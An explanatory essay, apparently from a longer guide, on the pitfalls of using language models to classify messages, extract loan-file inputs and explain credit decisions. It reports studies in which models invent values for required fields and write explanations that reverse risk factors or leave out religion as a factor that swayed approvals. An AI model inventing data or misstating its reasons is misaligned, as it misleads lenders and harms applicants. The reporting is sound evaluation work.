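Lowering the temperature can make verdicts substantially more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports tests of two small OpenAI models that graded other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some models don't let users set the temperature, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In that study, three runs of GPT-5 each had a success rate of about 96%, but the number of valid results differed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements tested.

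Engineers can remove the variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. When they did, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out the same. The change slows the model down. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. A lender that runs its own model can switch on such a mode, but one that buys access depends on its provider to do so.

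### Ten answers are not ten votes

When a model's labels are unstable, classifying each message ten times and taking the majority label improves accuracy only if the model's errors vary between attempts. If each answer had an independent 86% chance of being right, the majority would almost always be right. But if the model always labels the same 86 of every 100 messages correctly and always mislabels the other 14, the majority is right for 86 messages, the same as a single answer.

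Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured where real models fall between those extremes. Seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments. Zhang and Martinez used human labels to determine which judgments were right.

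The statistical model in the study, a beta-binomial, gives each item its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. The repeated answers are then like tosses of that item's own weighted coin. A number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the answers to one item resemble each other. N repeated answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For Qwen3-8B, ρ was 0.711, so ten answers were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.711), or about 1.35. More repeats hardly help, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.41 here. Across all the models and prompts on the part of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeats were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgments.

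In simulations where the correct answer was known, a single answer was right about 86% of the time. A majority vote of ten answers was right 99.6% of the time when the answers were independent, but 88.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and 86.7% at 0.75. At those correlations, the lender would pay ten times as much for almost no improvement. The correlation showed no relation to model size in the experiment, but the models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones could behave differently.

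Repeated answers also make a model seem more reliable than it is. When Zhang and Martinez estimated error rates from the answers alone, treating them as independent, the estimates were too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The estimated sum of the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates was typically 31 percentage points too low. The beta-binomial version was much closer but still had a median error of 13 points. A model can misread a message the same way ten times, so identical answers don't show that it is right.

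In most settings, adding human labels for 10% of the items cut the error in the estimated share of positives from about 12 points to 3. The labels did not help the model identify which of the remaining items were positive. By checking a sample, the lender could estimate more accurately how many hardship messages it gets, but this would not help it find the ones it hadn't checked.

### Two good models, different mistakes

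Suppose a lender replaces one model with another, and each sorts 90% of the same 1,000 messages correctly into "hardship" and "not hardship". If both make the same 100 mistakes, no customer will notice the change. If their mistakes don't overlap, 200 messages get a different label even though the accuracy is still 90%.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) measured how much models' answers overlap, using stored answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. Any two models with accuracy above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. The amount of disagreement partly reflects how many questions the models got wrong. Two models that are each 95% accurate can differ on at most 10% of items, so on an easy sorting task, swapping one for the other would affect fewer people. That limit is still twice the error rate, and accuracy scores don't show how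 close a pair of models comes to it.

Yang and Wang also used eight language models to rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. Every model's scores showed that the programme helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, an 84% difference, and was always below the 0.44 estimated from human grades. The model that agreed best with the human graders on individual essays did not produce the largest estimate, which was the closest to 0.44, so good agreement on essays did not guarantee an accurate estimate of the programme's benefit.

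A simulation in the same paper shows how swapping annotators can move errors from one group to another. One artificial annotator, 93.6% accurate, missed 25% of the true cases in the first group and 1% in the second. Another, 93.8% accurate, missed 3% in the first and 30% in the second. If the groups were restaurants and shops, and the true cases were struggling owners, a lender that switched from the first annotator to the second would be slightly more accurate overall but would fail to send 30% of struggling shop owners to the specialists, up from 1%.

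Different models make different mistakes, so the lender should usually learn more from a second model's answer than from a tenth answer from the first. If the two models disagree about a message, it is a good candidate for a person to read.

### When the provider changes the model

A lender that buys access to a model will eventually have to replace it. Fang and colleagues warn that hosted models can change silently. The usual protection is to pin a version, which means requesting a dated release instead of a general name that can switch to a newer one. Pinning only postpones the change. According to Private DevOps, OpenAI told developers in June 2026 that it would withdraw six dated versions on 11 December, including the GPT-5 release of August 2025. That release will have been available for 16 months, about as long as the lender might wait to see which loans in a single batch default.

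Notice periods can be shorter. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Requests to the old model then fail, which is inconvenient but obvious. Under Databricks' *retired models policy*, calls to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 19 November 2026, at the same price. A sorter built on the older model would have kept producing labels that day without an error message, but the labels would have come from a model the lender might never have tested. A company that runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own servers avoids forced retirement but has to maintain the servers.

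Before switching, the lender needs a set of messages with labels it trusts. Fang and colleagues advise keeping these messages out of the prompt's examples, balancing them across categories, and setting the required level of agreement in advance. Balance matters for rare categories because a random sample of 200 messages would contain only about ten from struggling customers, too few to measure recall. With 100 such messages, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

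The lender should also run the old and new models on last month's 10,000 messages and compare their labels. Where the labels agree, the models are equally right or wrong, so staff need to read only the messages where they differ. Suppose there are 400, and the new model is right on 220 of them and the old one on 180. Accuracy rises by 0.4 percentage points, but 400 customers get different treatment, which is worse than before for 180 of them. Staff can then look at who those 180 are.

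When the lender changes models, it needs to reset any confidence threshold, because a score of 95% from the new model may not reflect the same accuracy as 95% from the old one. It also needs to revisit the prompt, because wording that suited one model may not suit the next. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. If the lender also stores the model version and the exact prompt with each label, then when a later test fails, it can find the customers whose messages went to the wrong team and contact them.

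## Using a language model to extract the inputs of a classifier

A lender that doesn't want a language model to assess applications can still use one to extract the scorecard's inputs from the documents. The scorecard's formula stays the same, but its inputs now come from a model that makes different mistakes than a clerk would.

### One file, from documents to score

The bakery's file contains a tax return, bank statements, a statement from the company that financed its ovens, and the owner's letter about the flood. Software converts the scanned pages to text, or passes them as images to a model that can read them. The extractor receives the documents and a schema, which lists the fields to fill in, with the type and meaning of each. The lender's schema has three fields: annual income in dollars, outstanding debt in dollars, and late payments in the past two years. The extractor returns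 150,000, 120,000 and 2 in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Ordinary code converts the dollar amounts to units of $100,000, and the scorecard returns the same 20% as before.

An extractor can also supply inputs that no clerk had time to record, such as whether any letter mentions that a supplier has stopped extending credit to the business. The extractor in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), for example, reads a text, picks a value for each field from a fixed list, and adds a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate model then makes the prediction.

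### Kinds of extraction error

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. A structural error is output that other software can't use, such as broken JSON. An omission is a missing value that the document does contain. A hallucination is a value the document doesn't contain. An accuracy error is a value the extractor got wrong. Structural errors are the least dangerous for a lender, because they stop the file from going further. Accuracy errors are worth splitting up, because a figure taken from the wrong company needs a different check from a figure in the wrong unit. The table shows how some of these errors would affect the bakery's score.

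| Error | What reaches the scorecard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Income $150,000, debt $120,000, two late payments | 20% |
| Omission | No late payments, because software turned a blank into a zero | 7% |
| Invention | Debt of $0, although the file contains no debt statement | 12% |
| Wrong attribution | Income of $400,000, which belongs to the owner's other company | 3% |
| Wrong period | Income of $12,500, which is for one month | 43% |
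| Wrong unit | Debt of $120, from a statement in thousands of dollars | 12% |

With a cut-off of 25%, only extracting the wrong period would make the lender refuse the bakery a loan. The other errors matter more for riskier businesses. If a business with two late payments has a true score of 30%, omitting those payments lowers the score to 11%, and the lender makes a loan it should have refused.

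Wrong attribution is particularly hard to catch because the figure is in the file. Test sets may also contain few such errors. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), which studies question answering on financial documents, reports that misrepresentation makes up 81.3% of the errors in the earlier PHANTOM benchmark. It also reports that reviewers of PHANTOM noted its limited coverage of errors such as swapped entities. A detector could do well on such a benchmark and still fail to flag income taken from the owner's other company.

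Ferguson and colleagues tested six of the leading models at the time on 35 PDF documents. Ten of these were credit agreements, the documents most relevant to a lender. They averaged 137 pages, and the models had to extract 13 fields from them. Four models got between 81% and 87% of the fields right. The other two, both versions of Claude, could not accept files that long. On company filings with 369 fields, no model produced usable output. Newer models probably do much better, and extracting the lender's three fields is an easier task.

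The study also found that valid JSON is a poor guide to whether the values are right. On sports results, 90% of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed, partly because the scoring penalised differences in structure even where most values were correct. Providers offer a structured-output mode that forces the output to fit the schema, but this doesn't ensure that the values are correct. In that mode, GPT-5's score on the credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%.

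Accuracy per field also makes an extractor look better than it is, since one wrong field can make a whole file unusable. If errors were independent, an extractor that got 87% of fields right would get all three of the lender's fields right in 66% of files. At 99% per field, it would get all three right in 97% of files. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026), which reports a test on 45 financial documents, therefore also counts the documents with at least one wrong critical field, such as an amount. It counts documents with an invented field separately.

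### Why an invented value is harder to notice than a blank

If the debt field is blank, a simple rule can hold the application and request the missing statement from the applicant. If the language model instead invents a debt of $80,000, the figure has the right type and a plausible size, so it passes the checks that catch typing errors. Invented figures also improve the lender's statistics, since if 50 of 1,000 files lack a debt statement, filling in those fields raises the completion rate from 95% to 100%. When the number of late payments is missing, the model is most likely to invent a zero, which looks the same as a clean record.

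Requiring a model to fill in a field can cause it to invent a value. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that could not be answered from the material provided. One test gave the models a social media post with its numbers of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a required sentiment field. When the schema also allowed the value "insufficient evidence", it never invented one. That option helped the nine open-weight models in the study only a little, and they still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials.

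Telling models not to infer sentiment cut the rate of inventions in prose from 39% to 4%, but it made no difference for four of the six models tested when the output had required fields. A developer who tests a prompt in a chat window and then adds a schema could lose the instruction's protection without noticing.

The models invented answers most often in fields that left no room for a caveat. In a second test, the input was a support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. Three Claude models invented nothing in this test, although one of them, Sonnet 4.6, had invented a reaction to the post in 90% of trials in the first test. Usman didn't test amounts of money, but a number field leaves no room for a caveat either. Because Sonnet 4.6 behaved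 so differently on two kinds of document, the lender can learn how its own extractor handles loan files only by testing it on them.

Some developers instruct the model to invent values. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models turn images into structured data, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't find. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one, and otherwise the first allowed answer listed. It should return null only if the schema permits it. If the lender copied these rules for a field whose allowed answers were "no" and "yes", in that order, every business with a missing letter would get a "no".

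The lender can measure this problem with a small test. It should allow "not found" in every field, remove the debt statements from 100 complete files, and count how often the extractor still returns a debt. If that never happens, the true rate is probably below 3%.

### What noise does to a weight

Even an extractor that never invents anything will make errors, and these affect the scorecard's weights if the lender fits them to extracted data. Suppose the extracted income w equals the true income x plus an error u:

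w = x + u

The error is "classical" if it averages zero and is unrelated to the true income and to the outcome. In a linear regression with one input, the slope is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. Classical error leaves the covariance unchanged, because u is unrelated to the outcome, but it raises the variance from var(x) to var(x) + var(u). The slope therefore shrinks:

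slope with noise = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u))

If true incomes have a standard deviation of $50,000 and the errors have a standard deviation of $25,000, the factor is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8, with the variances in the scorecard's units. The income weight would shrink from −0.8 to about −0.64. The formula is exact for linear regression but only approximate for a logistic scorecard. With several inputs, an error in one can also shift the weights of the others.

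Errors that aren't classical can have other effects. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) allow errors to be related to other factors that affect the outcome. In their simulations, estimated slopes were sometimes close to half the true ones and sometimes well above them. A lender's data might contain such errors if struggling businesses send worse scans.

The shrunken weight of −0.64 is too small in magnitude if the lender wants to know how much income protects a business from default. It is about right for scoring the next application from an extracted income, because unusually high extracted incomes are partly the result of errors. A business whose extracted income is $100,000 above average has, on average, a true income only $80,000 above average, and the smaller weight corrects for this difference.

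### A warning sign in the letters

The same thing happens with a yes-or-no field. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a letter in their file showing that a supplier has stopped giving them credit. Of these applicants, 20% default, compared with 5% of the others. The extractor correctly flags 90% of the files that contain such a letter (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the files that don't (a specificity of 95%). Its errors are unrelated to default.

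Of 1,000 businesses that apply, 100 have the warning sign, and the extractor flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. About 20 of the 135 flagged businesses default, 18 with the sign and about two without it, for a default rate of 15%. A scorecard trained on these flags assigns a default rate of 15% to flagged businesses and about 5.2% to unflagged ones. Both rates are correct for the flags the scorecard will receive, but they differ from the rates for businesses that do and don't have the sign.

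Now suppose the provider updates the model and specificity falls to 90%.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 90 |
| All flagged | 135 | 180 |
| Default rate, flagged | 15% | 12.5% |
| Default rate, unflagged | 5.2% | 5.2% |

The scorecard still assigns flagged businesses a 15% risk of default, although only 12.5% of them now default. The error is larger for the 45 additional businesses with a false flag, whose real risk is 5%. In the original data, a flag multiplies the odds of default by about 3.2. If the scorecard uses the flag as a fourth input with that effect, a business that would otherwise score 10% scores 26% with a false flag, and the lender refuses it. The scorecard itself has not changed, and testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

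The lender can notice the extra flags long before it notices the change in defaults. With 1,000 applications a month, the number of flags would usually vary by chance between about 114 and 156, so 180 stands out in the first month. The default rate takes many months to appear, and even then, the lender cannot reliably distinguish 12.5% from 15% with 180 loans.

### Stable errors and changing errors

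A scorecard can therefore predict well from noisy fields as long as the noise stays the same. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, using simulated data for medical models, which often use logistic regression, as the lender does. They fitted models to inputs with one level of random error and applied them to inputs with another. They measured calibration by its slope, which is 1 when the predictions have the right spread, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. They measured ranking as the chance that a person who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't.

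| Errors when the model is in use | Ranking, fitted data | Ranking, in use | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the fitted data | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Larger | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Smaller | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.1 |

More accurate inputs improved the ranking but made the probabilities wrong, and the same applies to the lender. If an update raised the extractor's specificity from 95% to 99%, 18.6% of flagged businesses would default, but the scorecard would still predict 15%, so the lender would lend to them too freely. The update could therefore cause losses unless the lender also refits the scorecard.

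Some evidence suggests that a default model can work well with text from a language model when the lender uses the same process throughout. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, studied 2,460 loans by a Chinese bank to small businesses. They had ChatGPT rewrite the loan officers' assessments, then trained default models on the original texts and on the rewritten ones. Models with either kind of text predicted defaults better than models with structured data alone, and in most comparisons the rewritten texts gave better predictions than the originals. Only 60 of the loans defaulted, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

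Lenders probably break this consistency most often by training the scorecard on clerks' entries and then switching to an extractor. If the clerks recorded the warning sign perfectly, the scorecard would have learned a 20% risk for flagged businesses, but the businesses flagged by the extractor would have a risk of only 15%. Real clerks also make errors, so the gap could be smaller, but their errors are unlikely to match the extractor's. The lender's later training data will mix both sources, and the lender can separate them only if it has recorded whether each value came from a clerk or from a particular version of the extractor.

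Changing the extractor breaks the consistency again, whether the lender or the provider makes the change. An extractor that never changes can also lead to inaccurate risk estimates if its error rate differs between groups of applicants, because the scorecard learns one average risk for a flag and applies it to every group.

Errors related to the outcome have a similar effect. In another simulation by Luijken and colleagues, the inputs became noisier only for people who later had the outcome. The calibration slope fell to 0.55, and ranking performance fell from 0.71 to 0.66. For the lender, this could happen if businesses close to failure began sending incomplete statements.

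### Two studies of statistical conclusions

Two recent studies show how much errors by language models can distort statistical inference, in which researchers estimate a relationship or test whether it exists. Neither study measures how such errors affect live decisions about individual cases.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science. They used 18 models and several prompts per task to generate 13 million labels, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with human labels and one with the model's labels, and compared the conclusions. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if those labels showed a significant difference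 that the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. This happened even with accurate labelling. In one task, some setups scored 93% on a combined measure of precision and recall but still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Errors were most frequent near the threshold for statistical significance, where a tiny change in the estimate can count as a wrong conclusion, so the 31% somewhat overstates the problem. However, error rates remained substantial further from the threshold. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

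The labels in this study were the outcome of the regression, whereas the lender's extractor supplies inputs, so the 31% doesn't mean that a lender would get 31% of its loan decisions wrong. The closest equivalent in lending would be to have a language model read collection notes to decide which past loans had defaulted, then use those labels to work out what causes default.

Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, studies extracted inputs in medical research. A data vendor extracts facts from patients' records and sells them to researchers, who use them to estimate how each factor changes the rate of an event such as death. The vendor has checked a sample of records by hand, but the researchers see only a summary of how accurate the extraction was.

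In Sondhi's correction, the researcher regresses the true values on the extracted ones in the checked sample. With a single input, the researcher then divides the estimated weight by the slope of that regression. In the income example the slope would be 0.8, and −0.64 / 0.8 gives back −0.8. With several inputs, a matrix replaces the slope, so the correction also covers related errors in different fields.

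In simulations with 1,500 study records and 300 checked ones, ignoring the errors made one weight about 19% too small and another about 50% too small. After the correction, all four weights were within 0.03 of their true values, which ranged in size from 0.35 to 0.60. One weight that had been almost right became slightly less accurate. The method is less reliable for yes-or-no fields. For those fields, intervals that should have contained the true weight 95% of the time did so only about 88% of the time when the errors departed mildly from the method's assumptions.

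Two extractors with identical precision and recall can bias a buyer's analysis by different amounts, because these measures don't show how errors in different fields are correlated. Sondhi therefore recommends that vendors report the matrix itself, along with estimates of its uncertainty.

A lender should not put corrected weights into a live scorecard that still receives noisy fields. The correction recovers the weight for true income, −0.8, but the best weight for extracted income is −0.64, so the corrected scorecard's predictions would be too extreme. The corrected weight is useful for understanding how true income relates to default, for instance when the lender is deciding whether to offer a lower rate to businesses that raise their income.

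### Finding the errors and allowing for them

The most important safeguard is to have people check a random sample of files against the original documents. Monitoring only the number of flags can miss errors that offset each other. If sensitivity fell to 45% and specificity fell to 90%, the extractor would flag 45 businesses correctly and 90 incorrectly. The total would still be 135, but only 10% of the flagged businesses would default.

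With 300 random files, the lender could measure specificity to within about three percentage points. The margin for sensitivity would be about 11 points, because only about 30 of the files would contain the warning sign. The lender therefore again needs extra examples of the rare case. Fang and colleagues advise sampling separately from any subgroups to be compared. They also suggest that a strong model, preferably different from the one being tested, can draft the reference answers for people to verify. This saves time, but the checkers may accept plausible mistakes.

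The checked sample also lets the lender correct its totals. The true share of businesses with the warning sign is

(share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

where the false-flag rate is 1 minus the specificity. Before the update this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, and after it (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), also 10%. The lender can conclude that the extractor changed and its customers didn't.

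Baumann and colleagues tested more elaborate corrections, which combine a few human labels with many from a model. These reduced false findings, with one method reaching the intended 5%, but could increase the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false findings in only about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when the model's labels were added without a correction. So for some questions, the lender may learn more from having people read 100 files carefully than from having a model label every file.

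Canen and Enamorado propose a correction that needs no checked sample. It uses repeated measurements from separate parts of the data and assumes that their random errors are unrelated. In a reanalysis of speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%. The method treats the model's average answer as the truth, so it removes random variation but not a mistake that the model always makes. If the extractor always reads figures in thousands as figures in dollars, the lender still needs someone to check a statement to find the error.

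The simplest remedy for the scorecard is to keep the documents from past loans. Before switching to a new extractor, the lender can run it on the 1,000 old files whose outcomes it knows and refit the scorecard to the new fields. This restores calibration without waiting for new defaults, although it can't restore information that a worse extractor has lost. If the old documents are gone, the lender can still estimate in advance how the switch will affect the scorecard's predictions. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) sets out a procedure for this, using the example of a diabetes model that will receive self-reported weights instead of measured ones. The analyst picks the input that will change, describes how the new measurement relates to the old one, finds a realistic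 range for the differences, and simulates their effect on the predictions. The lender could find that range by running both extractors on the same recent files.

Errors in individual files need other checks. The extractor can return a source link with each value, giving the page and the exact words it came from, and software can confirm that those words are there. This catches most invented values. It doesn't catch the $12,500 of monthly income, because that figure is on the page, but the link lets a person find the line and see the word "monthly" in a few seconds. Links work less well for counts, because links to two late payments by the bakery can't rule out a third.

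Another option is to train a small classifier to predict which values are wrong. *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) describes one that uses the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. The lender could send the flagged values to a clerk. The lender would need a set of checked values to train the classifier on and access to the hidden states, which in practice means running an open model.

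Finally, the lender has to test the extractor and the scorecard separately, and then test the whole pipeline. A test of the whole pipeline can miss errors that cancel out. If the extractor counts the bakery's debt twice and misses one late payment, the first error adds 0.6 to the total and the second subtracts 0.6, so the score is still 20%. A separate test of the extractor would find both errors, but it wouldn't show how much each one changes the score. Misreading the bakery's debt by $10,000 moves its score by less than one percentage point, while missing one late payment moves it from 20% to 12%.

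The lender can test the whole pipeline without waiting for loans to default. It takes the 300 checked files, runs the scorecard once with the checked values and once with the extracted ones, and counts how many decisions differ. If 12 do, staff can read those 12 files, find the field that changed the decision in each, and fix those extraction errors before the others.

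## Explaining decisions and testing for discrimination

A lender may have to give a rejected applicant the real reasons for the decision, and may also have to treat that applicant as it would a similar applicant from another group. Pratama and Tseng (2026) write in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that applicants who are refused credit have a right to know why in most jurisdictions, and that supervisors want to know whether the stated reason is the one that decided the case. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set rules for the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. A language model can interfere with both duties, sometimes through a single extraction error.

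### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of $200,000, debts of $100,000 and 0.5 late payments. The scorecard gives this applicant a total, z, of −2.8. Each input's contribution to another applicant's score is its weight times the difference between that applicant's value and the average. The table shows these contributions for the bakery, once with its true income and once with the misread monthly figure of $12,500.

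| | Correct income | Misread income |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Income | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Debt | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Late payments | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total (z) | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Probability of default | 20% | 43% |

SHAP, the most common attribution method for complex models, produces the same kind of sum. It writes a model's output as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

where φ₀ is the baseline and each other φ is the contribution of one input. The difficulty is that inputs can interact. If a model adds 1.0 to the total only for businesses that have both high debt and late payments, then whichever of the two facts comes second seems to cause the whole increase. SHAP averages over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive, so here each gets 0.5.

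In the right-hand column of the table, income is the main reason for refusing the bakery. This correctly describes how the scorecard reached its decision, but the bakery actually earns $150,000 and should have got its loan. SHAP can't detect the mistake because it starts from the extracted value, not the tax return. The lender can make the mistake easier to catch by printing that value in the notice. An owner will probably call if the notice says "annual income of $12,500", but may just give up if it only says "income too low".

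Attribution can also mislead when all the inputs are correct. Pratama and Tseng trained a default model on a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loan applications. Its inputs included a loan grade that already reflected the interest rate and the applicant's credit history. The grade came second in the SHAP ranking, while the record of a previous default came sixteenth out of 17. A notice written from that ranking would leave out the previous default, even though the default had helped to set the grade. The ranking also depends on the method. LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around one case, shared eight of its top ten inputs with SHAP, but its top input ranked eleventh under SHAP.

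### When a language model writes the notice

Few applicants could make sense of "+1.5", so some developers pass the attributions to a language model, which turns them into a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and checked one of its explanations line by line. The predictive part, which combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network, performed well, giving a randomly chosen defaulter a higher score than a randomly chosen good payer 95.4% of the time. But at the chosen cut-offs, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a random forest, a simpler tree-based model.

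The applicant in the audited case was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model put the probability of default at 94%. The language model received the main factors, each with a sign showing whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, and instructions to describe them without jargon or numbers. It wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans all raised the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. A loan officer in a hurry would probably have approved the explanation because it was fluent.

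A single case can't establish a failure rate. The explanation also came from phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2023 that is tiny and old by current standards. Pratama and Tseng chose it because it could run cheaply on the same hardware as the scoring service. They suspect that it relied on general assumptions about credit, such as that venture lending is risky, when the attributions contradicted them.

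Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested more capable models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model on 39,239 loans with 24 inputs, then asked each language model to rank the inputs for 500 test loans. When the prompt contained the correct ranking, the language models copied it correctly in all but one of 3,000 outputs. The exception changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

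Without the ranking, the language models had to infer the reasons from the applicant's details and the predicted probability. Across the six combinations of language model and credit model, an average of 6% to 23% of the four factors named were among the true top four. Three combinations did worse than picking four of the 24 inputs at random, which would get 17% right. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to 18–52%.

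So a lender should never ask a language model to guess why a scorecard refused someone. It is less clear whether a modern model can safely turn the right attributions into prose, because Geng and colleagues tested only ranked lists, where a model can't make phi-2's mistake of reversing a direction. I expect current models to make that mistake much less often, but the lender can still check for it. Pratama and Tseng propose using software to confirm that every factor in the text was in the supplied list, that each direction matches its sign, and that the largest factor is included. If a check fails, the lender sends a standard template. With three inputs, the lender could use the template every time and lose very little.

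### A model's own account of its decision

A lender that uses a language model to judge applications has no short list of weights to consult. It can ask the model to explain a decision, and the model will give a plausible answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers leave out factors that influenced the decision. They gave seven models decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. Another language model proposed factors that might sway the decisions and, for each factor, wrote pairs of applications that differed only in that factor. They counted a factor as a hidden influence if one version succeeded significantly more often and the model making the decisions cited the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

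One factor in the loan applications was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the one it refused and a tolerable one in the one it approved.

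The 12.4% probably understates somewhat how often the model's explanations mentioned religion when it affected the decision. Some borderline decisions change for reasons unrelated to religion, and explanations of those changes are right to omit it. But chance alone would change decisions equally often in both directions, so it can't explain the 3.7 points. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found a similar problem in hiring, where models inferred race or gender from cues such as a candidate's college but showed no sign of this in their written reasoning.

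A model's account of its own decision is therefore not good evidence of the reason, although it can suggest what to test. If the stated reason is that debt was too high, the lender can lower the debt in the file and rerun the model, several times if the case is close. If the model still refuses, debt alone did not decide the outcome. If the model now approves, debt mattered, but the test can't rule out that religion mattered too. A lender that has to give reasons is in a much better position if the language model only extracts the inputs and the scorecard decides, because the lender can then calculate the reasons and has to verify only the inputs.

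### An unbiased classifier with unequal results

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but harms one group more than others. The usual first check is the selection-rate ratio, which is the share of a protected group that passes divided by the share of the majority group that passes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the four-fifths benchmark, under which a ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of adverse impact and the employer then has to show that its criterion is relevant to the job. The benchmark comes from employment, so a lender can use it only as a rough guide.

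An extractor alone can push the ratio between two groups' approval rates below 0.8. Suppose 1,000 businesses apply from each group, and 60% of each group qualify because their bank statements show steady revenue. The scorecard approves only the businesses for which it receives that evidence. The extractor finds the evidence for 95% of the qualified businesses in group A but only 75% in group B, perhaps because more of group B use small banks whose statements have an unusual layout.

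| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 600 |
| Evidence found, approved | 570 | 450 |
| Qualified but refused | 30 | 150 |
| Pass rate | 57% | 45% |

The ratio is 45 / 57, or 0.79. The scorecard is unbiased in the sense that it treats identical fields identically, and auditors who started from the extracted fields would find nothing wrong with it. The notices sent to the 150 qualified businesses in group B would also give a false reason, that the file showed no steady revenue.

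The lender can find this problem most easily by testing the extractor directly. With only 100 applicants from each group, the difference between pass rates of 57% and 45% could plausibly be due to chance. But if staff take 100 files from each group that they know contain the evidence, and the extractor finds it in 95 files from one group and 75 from the other, chance is a very unlikely explanation. This test is more sensitive because it leaves out unqualified businesses, which the lender would refuse in any case.

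The four-fifths threshold deserves less attention than it tends to get. If the extractor found the evidence for 77% of group B's qualified businesses instead of 75%, the ratio would be 0.81 and the pipeline would pass, but it would still wrongly refuse 138 businesses in group B and 30 in group A.

### Audits that change only the name

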